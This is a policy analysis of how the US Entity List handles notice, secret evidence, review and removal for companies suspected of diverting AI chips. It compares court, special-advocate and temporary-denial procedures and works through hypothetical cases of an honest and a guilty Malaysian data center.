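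A fact can also be true but prove very little. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon had relied largely on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. But many consumer electronics companies invest in the same technologies, and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award. A fact that is equally common among harmless and dangerous companies should not change the estimate of whether a company is dangerous.

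The published reason should also match the real one. BIS's standard statement that a company is "acting contrary to" American interests sounds like an accusation of misconduct. If BIS is worried about what the company can build, the company will waste its petition denying misconduct that nobody suspects. Officials who can't prove diversion may also turn to capability as an easier ground. A company listed for its capability can't reform without changing its owners or giving up its main product, so officials should at least keep checking whether its technology is still worth restricting.

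### Summaries of secret evidence

Even a high standard of proof does little good if nobody can challenge the evidence. Allen explains that American courts decide how much of the evidence a listed party may see by weighing how badly the listing hurts the party, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would harm the government's interests.

The simplest safeguard is an unclassified summary that gives the substance of the accusation and leaves out the source. In a 2012 case about Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness of using secret evidence, such as providing a summary. The court also held that the Treasury had to give the charity written reasons, even for accusations the charity had guessed correctly.

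The officials who made the accusation also write the summary, and they may leave out the date or name that the company needs to prove them wrong, as happened with the allegation about Yassin Kadi's companies in Albania. Al Haramain itself gained little, because the court decided that the Treasury's procedural failures had not affected the outcome.

### A judge reading alone

Another method is to show the evidence only to the judge. A US statute allows the Treasury to do this when someone challenges a listing made under the department's emergency economic powers. In 2003, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, that it had a right to see the classified evidence against it. DJI may face the same procedure over the reasons that the Pentagon blacked out.

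A judge can check that the file contains evidence, that it concerns the right company and that it supports what officials wrote. These checks would catch an error such as a misread percentage. But the judge hears only one side and doesn't know the company's business. If the file shows that servers left a data center in Johor at night, the judge can't tell whether they went to a repair shop and came back on Monday. If they did, the company could prove it with a receipt, but no one is allowed to tell the company what to look for.

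### Lawyers who may see what their clients may not

A court can also let the company's own lawyers read the evidence if they promise to keep it from their client. The Court of International Trade did this in the forced-labor cases, which allowed Ninestar's lawyers to make specific criticisms of the confidential record. Ninestar's *Amended Complaint* (2023) calls the evidence "virtually non-existent" and argues that officials drew unreasonable conclusions from old material.

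Ninestar still failed to get its listing suspended. The court pointed to a government memo describing corroborated information from an informant, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. But it ruled after hearing a real argument about the evidence, which nobody had the chance to make in a case like Changji Esquel's.

Camel's case had two categories of confidential information, one that the lawyers could see and another that the company's officers and directors could see. Camel asked the court to make some of the documents public or move them to the less restricted category, and the court refused. The refusal shows the method's main weakness, which is that a lawyer who reads that Camel took part in some event may need to ask a factory manager about it but is not allowed to.

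These documents were sensitive but not necessarily classified. To read classified evidence, the lawyers would need a security clearance and the government's permission to see that particular file. A foreign company's usual lawyers may not qualify, and officials would in effect help choose their opponent's lawyer.

### Special advocates

In a closed material procedure, the British government relies on evidence that it does not show to the other side. Security-cleared barristers called special advocates represent the excluded party's interests. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains that their role is to reduce the procedure's inherent unfairness. They can cross-examine officials, challenge weak inferences and argue for more disclosure.

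British courts used the procedure in a case about Iran's Bank Mellat. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with the bank because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear program. When the case reached the UK Supreme Court in 2013, the government persuaded the judges to hold their first secret hearing. The judges found that the secret material made no difference, and canceled the restriction. Secret evidence can therefore turn out to be unimportant, and an advocate who has read it can point that out.

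A special advocate is not the company's lawyer and generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the company after reading the secret evidence. The advocate can show that an intelligence report contradicts itself, but may not be able to find out whether the company has an innocent explanation.

The system also depends on experienced barristers agreeing to take part. In 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, told the attorney general that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects, according to a news report republished by The Pensive Quill (2024). One of their concerns was a lack of staff and training to support them. In *Washed-up*, Angus McCullough (2024) said he would return only if the government carried out the recommendations of Sir Duncan Ouseley, who had reviewed the procedure.

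The UK government defended the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security. The procedure can be better for both sides than public interest immunity, an older British method that Tomkins lists among the alternatives in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*. Under public interest immunity, a secret document normally stays out of the case, so the government can't use it to defend a sound listing and the company can't use it to challenge a bad one.

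### The General Court's closed-material rule

The EU has its own procedure in Article 105 of the *Rules of Procedure of the General Court* (2015). A party can give the judges information that affects the security or international relations of the EU or its member states, either voluntarily or because the court has asked for evidence.

The judges then follow much the same steps as in the 2013 *Kadi* judgment, including looking for a compromise such as a summary of the secret evidence. Under the rule, they may rely on undisclosed material only when they can't decide the case without it.

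The allegation about Kadi's bank in Sarajevo predates Article 105, but it shows how the rule could work. If the rule had been in force and an intelligence service had provided a report of the supposed planning session, the Commission could have shown the report to the judges, who could have told Kadi the date without naming the source.

Unlike the British system, the rule does not provide for a special advocate, so if the material stays secret, nobody argues against it on the listed party's behalf. The rule also works only if governments trust the EU General Court with their intelligence. The court adopted special security rules for this material, but a government may still refuse to hand over a report.

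### Supplier records, shipping data and informants

Much of the evidence in an AI chip case may not be secret in the way that an intercepted phone call is. Investigators can get invoices and serial numbers from the manufacturer, and shipping records from carriers and customs authorities. The company under investigation often has its own copies. If it already knows that investigators have visited its supplier, showing it the relevant invoices reveals little.

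Such records contain ordinary mistakes that the company is well placed to find. A clerk may confuse two firms with similar names, or a freight company's address may appear as the final destination. Servers sent abroad for repair may appear in the export data with no record of their return. If the documents reveal another customer's prices, officials can black out the prices or show them only to the company's lawyers.

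Other evidence takes technical knowledge to interpret. For example, the match between Sophgo's chip and the one in Huawei's processor was strong evidence of where the chip had ended up, but it did not show who had sent it there. A judge working alone might miss that difference. Logs of remote use are even harder to interpret, because a customer's internet address may belong to an intermediary in another country.

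Informants need the most protection, and their evidence also needs the most testing. An employee who reports smuggling may lose their job or face prison in China. But an informant may also be a competitor or someone the company fired. Officials should therefore look for details they can confirm from another source, such as a delivery that appears in shipping records.

They also have to make sure that two reports are independent. In the worked example, one warning sign raised the probability of diversion from 5 to 30 percent. A second, equally strong and independent sign would raise it to 77 percent. If the second report only repeats what the first informant told someone else, the probability should stay at 30 percent. The Camel file had a similar problem, since the university report cited an announcement that officials also listed as evidence. Camel could point this out because the task force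 had disclosed its sources. A company on the Entity List usually doesn't know how many sources BIS has, let alone whether they all come from the same person.

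## Ways to design notice, review and removal for AI chip listings

A government that suspects a chip buyer of diversion can warn it before listing it, or restrict it at once and hear its side soon afterwards. BIS does neither when it adds a company to the Entity List. It uses the second method for temporary denial orders, which are the best working model for a chip listing that is both quick and fair.

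### Notice and the risk of evasion

The main argument against a warning is that a guilty company will use it to stock up on chips or move the ones it has to a new firm. Senator Ron Wyden's *Letter to Trump Administration re Suspension of BIS Affiliates Rule* makes a similar point about ownership, arguing that suspending the rule gave affiliates of listed companies a year to restructure so that they could evade it if it came back.

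This is a good reason not to warn a suspected smuggler, but it is weaker when the company already knows it is under suspicion, as *Hesai* showed. It is also weak when BIS wants to list a company for what it makes. A Chinese chip designer could use a month's notice to stock up on ordinary parts, but it can't hide its products, and the headquarters rule already stops it from buying advanced chips without a license.

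A temporary restriction avoids most of the problem, because it takes effect before the company hears of it.

### How temporary denial orders work

A temporary denial order bars a company from taking part in US exports for up to 180 days. Under the regulation *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* (eCFR), BIS requests the order from the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement without telling the company. BIS must show that the order is needed to prevent an "imminent violation", which can mean one that is about to happen or one that is merely likely. The published order must describe the violation BIS wants to prevent and explain why there was no hearing.

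The company can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge provided by the Coast Guard. BIS has seven days to reply, and the judge has ten working days from the filing to recommend whether to uphold the order. The Under Secretary who runs BIS then has five working days to decide. Under these deadlines, the company should get an answer in about three weeks. The order stays in force during the appeal, so a smuggler can't appeal to gain time to buy chips.

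BIS must request any renewal at least 20 days before the order expires and normally has to send the company its request. The company can object in writing and gets a hearing if it asks for one. BIS can renew an order any number of times, for up to 180 days each time, or up to a year if it shows a pattern of repeated violations.

Under the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security can also extend an order to anyone connected with the company through ownership, control or business dealings. This includes people and firms that become connected with it later, which addresses the worry about new shell companies.

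### What happened in two appeals

An appeal by Hans De Geetere and his Belgian company, described in the Federal Register's *In the Matter of* (2026), shows the limits of this procedure. BIS obtained an order against them in August 2022, accusing De Geetere of acquiring or trying to acquire goods under false pretenses for prohibited users or uses. It let the order expire in February 2023 and later put them on the Entity List. In February 2026 they appealed the expired order, citing new evidence from the Belgian government.

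The judge did not receive the case until May 6 because the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, had run out of funding. He recommended dismissing the appeal because the order no longer existed, and the Under Secretary agreed on May 26, about 15 weeks after the filing. Nobody ruled on the strength of the Belgian evidence. The judge had no power over the Entity List, but De Geetere could have sent the evidence to the ERC in a removal petition.

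The judge added that even if the order had still been in force and BIS had been wrong to seek it, he could not have made BIS hand over documents, investigate alleged false statements or publish a correction. In an earlier case, the Russian tour company Pegas Touristik appealed against an order covering Nordwind Airlines. A judge recommended dismissal in August 2023, and BIS accepted the recommendation, according to the Federal Register (2023). Two appeals are too few to show how often companies win, but De Geetere's shows that a three-week deadline can be missed for reasons unrelated to the case.

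A version for chip listings should therefore stop BIS from renewing a temporary restriction indefinitely. If BIS wants to keep a company restricted after 180 days, the ERC should have to vote for a full listing after reading the company's answer. The judge should also be able to demand documents and should keep the case if BIS moves the company from one list to another.

### Reasons, deadlines and staff

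Moloney argues that after BIS restricts a company, it should explain specifically why the company's activities are a risk. The proposed model is the "Ralls letter" used by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments that reviews foreign takeovers. The letter, named after the 2014 *Ralls* ruling, tells a company the factual basis for the government's concerns.

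Giving detailed reasons for a listing shows a smuggler what officials know and may expose an informant. BIS can reduce these risks by putting the details in a private letter and leaving out how it learned them. The information is also less useful to a company already under restriction than to one that can still buy chips.

Moloney also wants the ERC to cite the provision of ECRA behind each listing and to say which department's concerns it relied on. The citation would not help much, because the act's purposes are so broad that almost any chip company fits one of them, but a company might at least learn from it whether BIS objects to its conduct or to its technology. Naming the department has a real drawback, since foreign governments would know whom to lobby, and the company mainly needs to know what the objection is.

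The proposal on deadlines is to give the ERC 60 days instead of 30 to vote on a removal, or to tell each company how long its case will probably take. This would be more realistic than the present limit, but it wouldn't cap the whole wait unless the deadline ran from the day BIS receives the petition rather than the day the chair circulates it.

More staff would make any deadline easier to meet. A 2022 BIS directory listed only three staff members for the ERC, although specialists in the member departments contribute to its decisions. Moloney points out that when Congress gave CFIUS more work, it also authorized $20 million a year to pay for it. BIS has even less capacity to check facts abroad. Representative Kamlager-Dove says it has only 11 export control officers worldwide, and she supports a bill to require at least 30. Visiting each of the 143 companies that BIS listed between March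 and October 2025 once would have meant 13 visits per officer, or about five with 30 officers. These figures don't account for visits that China would not allow.

Moloney's last request is an annual report to Congress, with a public version. An August 2025 law partly meets this request by requiring yearly reports to Congress on license applications and end-use checks involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Adding the number of removal petitions, their outcomes and the waiting times would reveal no secrets and would let outsiders calculate the petitions' success rate for the first time.

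### Who should check the decision

| Reviewer | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Canceling a listing that has no evidence behind it | Often slow, and deferential on security |
| Administrative law judge | Quick hearing on disputed facts | Now only advises the head of BIS |
| Inspector inside Commerce | Checking the file before publication | Works for the department that may have made the mistake |
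| Office like the UN Ombudsperson | Interviewing the company and judging reform | Depends on governments to accept its advice |

Shi favors review by courts and argues that making it more disciplined would make American foreign policy more credible without weakening security. To allow this, Congress would have to remove ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. Critics can fairly reply that lawsuits are slow and that a judge might lift the restrictions on a dangerous company, and nobody could recover the chips it then bought. But WuXi AppTec got its Pentagon listing suspended about eight weeks after it sued, because the mistakes in the listing were obvious. In harder cases, a court can leave the listing in place while officials reconsider, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai.

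An administrative law judge could hear the company much sooner, and a judge borrowed from the Coast Guard would not be a BIS employee. But the Under Secretary can reject the judge's recommendation. Congress could make the judge's findings of fact binding and leave the policy decision to the ERC. If the judge found that the servers were still in the building, the ERC could not list the company for shipping them away, though it could still list it for another reason.

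An inspector inside Commerce would be less independent but could read every file before BIS publishes a name. The inspector might have noticed the two names for one Chengdu company, or asked what PowerAir had to do with Sophgo. Companies would have little reason to trust this person as their only reviewer. The job is still worth creating because it requires no hearing or disclosure, and the inspector would catch some mistakes before they did harm.

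An office modeled on the UN Ombudsperson would suit companies that claim to have reformed. It could spend several months interviewing their managers and inspecting their records and machines, then recommend removal. If the office followed the UN procedure fully, its recommendation would take effect unless every department on the ERC voted to keep the company listed.

### Whether a government would trust an outsider with a rival's company

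The United States would probably not give that power to a foreigner, at least for a company like Huawei. Members of the Security Council all wanted the sanctions on Al-Qaeda to work, and European courts had made clear that they would stop enforcing listings without evidence. But the United States runs the Entity List alone and made it partly to stay ahead of China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, as saying of the remote access rule that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Given that opposition, an official who recommended removing a major Chinese chip designer would soon lose the job.

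A narrower version could give the power to an American with a security clearance, appointed for a fixed term outside BIS, who would check only whether the facts are right and whether promised reforms have happened. The ERC would still decide whether a company's technology is too dangerous to support. Huawei would stay listed, but the review would help a data center in Johor that officials had confused with another firm.

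The limit would let BIS keep a doubtful diversion case from the reviewer by describing it as a capability case. The reviewer would therefore need to see the original proposal and check that the stated ground was the real one.

### Votes, expiry and conditions

The simplest change to removal would be to let a majority of the ERC approve it, which would greatly improve a good petition's chances. To keep the benefit of the veto, a rule could let an objecting department delay a removal for, say, 60 days and explain its objection to the others in writing. If the departments could not agree after that, the majority would decide, and the objecting department could still appeal to a higher committee.

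A listing could also expire after three years unless the ERC voted to renew it, so that no company stayed listed just because its entry was forgotten. But if this rule covered all 3,400-plus entries, the ERC would have to reconsider over 1,100 a year, or more than four every working day. It would probably renew them in batches, much as the EU does with its Russia sanctions, and it might let a dangerous company's listing lapse by accident. Applying the rule only to new AI chip listings at first would keep the number manageable, and the ERC is already supposed to review every entry each year.

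The rules must also say what happens when officials miss a deadline. If nothing happens, officials can ignore it. If the company automatically comes off the list, a funding lapse like the one in De Geetere's case could remove a smuggler. A missed deadline could instead move the company from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which would give it some chance of a license while still letting BIS refuse one.

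Conditional removal suits AI chips better than most goods, because officials can count the chips and may soon be able to track them. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) also describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

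A company could come off the list on condition that it runs such software, allows unannounced inspections and reports its largest customers. However, a chip can stay in Johor while a forbidden customer uses it from Shanghai, and a dishonest operator might tamper with the software. Inspectors would therefore also have to check customer accounts and payments, and occasionally compare serial numbers in person.

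Compliance with an ownership condition is easier to fake. A listed shareholder might sell to a friend who promises to sell the shares back later, so BIS should ask for the sale contract and the source of the buyer's money. BIS should also say when the conditions end. An honest company might accept two years of audits to get its suppliers back, but it has less reason to agree to permanent supervision by a foreign government.

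### What Congress has proposed

Most of the bills from 2025 and 2026 would make it easier to restrict companies or harder to release them. Of these, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026) deals most directly with the ERC. It would let any member department submit a proposal to the committee without going through the chair. The committee would have to vote within 30 days of the submission, with one possible 15-day extension to gather information, and the chair could not override the result.

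Inside Trade's *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (2026) links the bill to some House Republicans' view that BIS is too lenient. Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Introduces Legislation to Limit Chinese Communist Party Influence on American Technology* (2026) defends the Senate version as a way to make the list "fast, decisive, and enforceable". That argument is reasonable, given how long some approved names have waited. But the bill sets no deadline for publishing a decision, so it would not prevent another delay like DeepSeek's.

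The bill would also allow a company to be listed if it is "at risk of engaging" in harmful activities, and it omits the words "significant", "reasonable cause" and "specific and articulable facts". BIS's regulation might still impose those requirements, but the statute would not. Every company listed under the bill would face a presumption of denial for all items unless a majority of the departments that voted to list it chose a milder policy. If the ERC voted three to one for a listing, two of those three could set the terms, and the department that voted against the listing would have no say in them.

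The same clock would apply to removals. It would improve on the present one only for a company that finds a department to sponsor its removal, because the bill gives companies no right to submit a proposal themselves. The bill also keeps the unanimity rule for removals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The Senate version has a Democratic cosponsor, Mark Kelly, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List* (2026).

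Another bill would put the Chinese police's forensic institute back on the list, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bicameral Republican Bill Would Return Chinese Science Institute to Entity List* (2025). BIS would have to relist it within 60 days unless the President certified that the institute was not acting against US foreign policy interests and had no part in abuses in Xinjiang, according to congress.wiki's *Confronting CCP Human Rights Abusers Act*. The bill at least ties the decision to the institute's conduct, which the fentanyl bargain did not. But if Congress can reverse a removal by statute, a company has to persuade politicians as well as the ERC.

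Other members want to restrict companies based on who owns them. congress.wiki's *Stop Shells Act* describes a bill that would write the 50 percent ownership rule into law and let the Secretary of Commerce grant waivers case by case. An innocent affiliate might find a waiver from one official easier to get than the unanimous vote that the suspended Affiliates Rule requires. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Legislative Update*, the ADVERSARIES Act would widen the legal definition of a "foreign person" to cover companies on the Entity List, the Section 1260H list and a third list of military users, and their majority-owned affiliates. One mistaken Pentagon listing could then make it easier for BIS to list a whole corporate group.

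On December 3, 2026, the last key senator agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. If that bill becomes law, a Chinese company removed from the Entity List still won't be able to buy the best chips, so removal would matter more to companies in places such as Malaysia.

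The industry's public objections have mostly been about sales. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) notes industry concerns about new limits on chipmaking tools. Industry also joined members of both parties in opposing cuts to BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. With more funding, BIS could answer petitions faster, but it could also spend the money on more listings.

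### An honest data center under two designs

Larkfield is an invented company that rents out AI chips in Johor. In September 2026 it bought 64 servers, and the invoices gave the address of its main hall. The cooling failed in November, so Larkfield moved the servers to a second hall across the city. In December an informant told BIS that the main hall was empty. Officials suspect that the servers went to China.

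Under the present design, the case might go as follows, assuming BIS takes five months to review each petition before the ERC sees it.

| Date | What happens | What Larkfield knows |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The chair circulates a proposal to list Larkfield | Nothing |
| February 10, 2027 | The ERC votes to list it | Nothing |
| March 1, 2027 | BIS publishes the listing, and suppliers stop selling | It poses a "significant risk" of diversion |
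| April 12, 2027 | Larkfield petitions, denying any sales to China | No more than before |
| October 13, 2027 | One department objects and the ERC refuses | The answer is no |
| January 10, 2028 | It petitions again with a full count of its chips | Still no details |
| July 12, 2028 | The ERC agrees to remove it | Nothing until BIS replies |
| August 1, 2028 | BIS publishes the removal | It is off the list, perhaps without learning why it was on it |

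Larkfield spends 17 months on the list. It could have cleared itself in April 2027 with a lease and some truck receipts, but it had no reason to think that moving servers across town was the problem. It eventually gets off the list because it happens to send a complete inventory.

The two-stage design also starts with a private vote and no warning to the company. But the first restriction ends after 180 days, on August 28, unless the ERC votes for a full listing.

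| Date | What happens | What Larkfield knows |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | BIS publishes a temporary restriction, and suppliers stop selling | It is under suspicion and will get a hearing |
| March 8, 2027 | BIS sends the unclassified facts | 64 servers were missing from the main hall in December |
| March 30, 2027 | Larkfield sends the lease, receipts and serial numbers | What it has to prove |
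| April 19, 2027 | An export control officer checks the servers in the second hall | The serial numbers match |
| May 3, 2027 | A judge hears both sides and reads the informant's report alone | The accusation, but not who made it |
| May 17, 2027 | The judge finds that the servers never left Johor | The finding and the reasons |
| June 1, 2027 | The ERC ends the restriction, and BIS publishes the reason | It is cleared |

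This takes three months. Some customers may have left by then, and a cautious supplier may not come back. But Larkfield can show its other customers and suppliers a published finding that BIS was mistaken about the servers.

### A guilty company under the same designs

Quillmark, another hypothetical company, bought the same number of servers and did sell them to a buyer in China. Under the current design, BIS lists it on March 1, 2027. The ERC refuses its petition, and the case uses few government resources.

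Under the two-stage design, Quillmark loses its suppliers on the same day, so the hearing does not give it time to buy more chips. But it learns on March 8 which servers BIS is asking about. It can then warn the buyer, look for the informant among the building's staff and forge a lease. On April 19 it might show the officer 64 other servers with new labels, so the officer should read the serial numbers from the machines themselves and compare them with the manufacturer's records. If the trick fails, the ERC can list Quillmark on June 1, and the government will have lost some staff time and revealed part of what it knew.

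The greater drawback is that a guilty company will sometimes win. Suppose BIS restricts 100 companies on evidence like this, 30 of them guilty, and the present design keeps all 70 honest ones on the list for 17 months and never releases a guilty one. The honest companies then spend a combined 1,190 months under restriction.

If the hearing clears 63 of the honest companies after three months and the other seven wait the full 17, the total time honest companies spend under restriction falls by 882 months, to 308. If the hearing also clears three guilty companies by mistake, it saves honest companies 294 months for each mistaken release. On these invented figures, the two-stage design is better unless releasing one guilty company does more harm than restricting an honest one for nearly 25 years. If guilty companies were good at forgery and the hearing cleared 12 of them, that threshold would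 fall to about six years, and the choice would be much closer.

Releasing Quillmark by mistake would do less harm than these figures suggest, because it is in Malaysia and its suppliers would still need a license under the country rule for most shipments of advanced chips. BIS could refuse the license or require regular counts. BIS could also impose a new temporary restriction the day it found new evidence.
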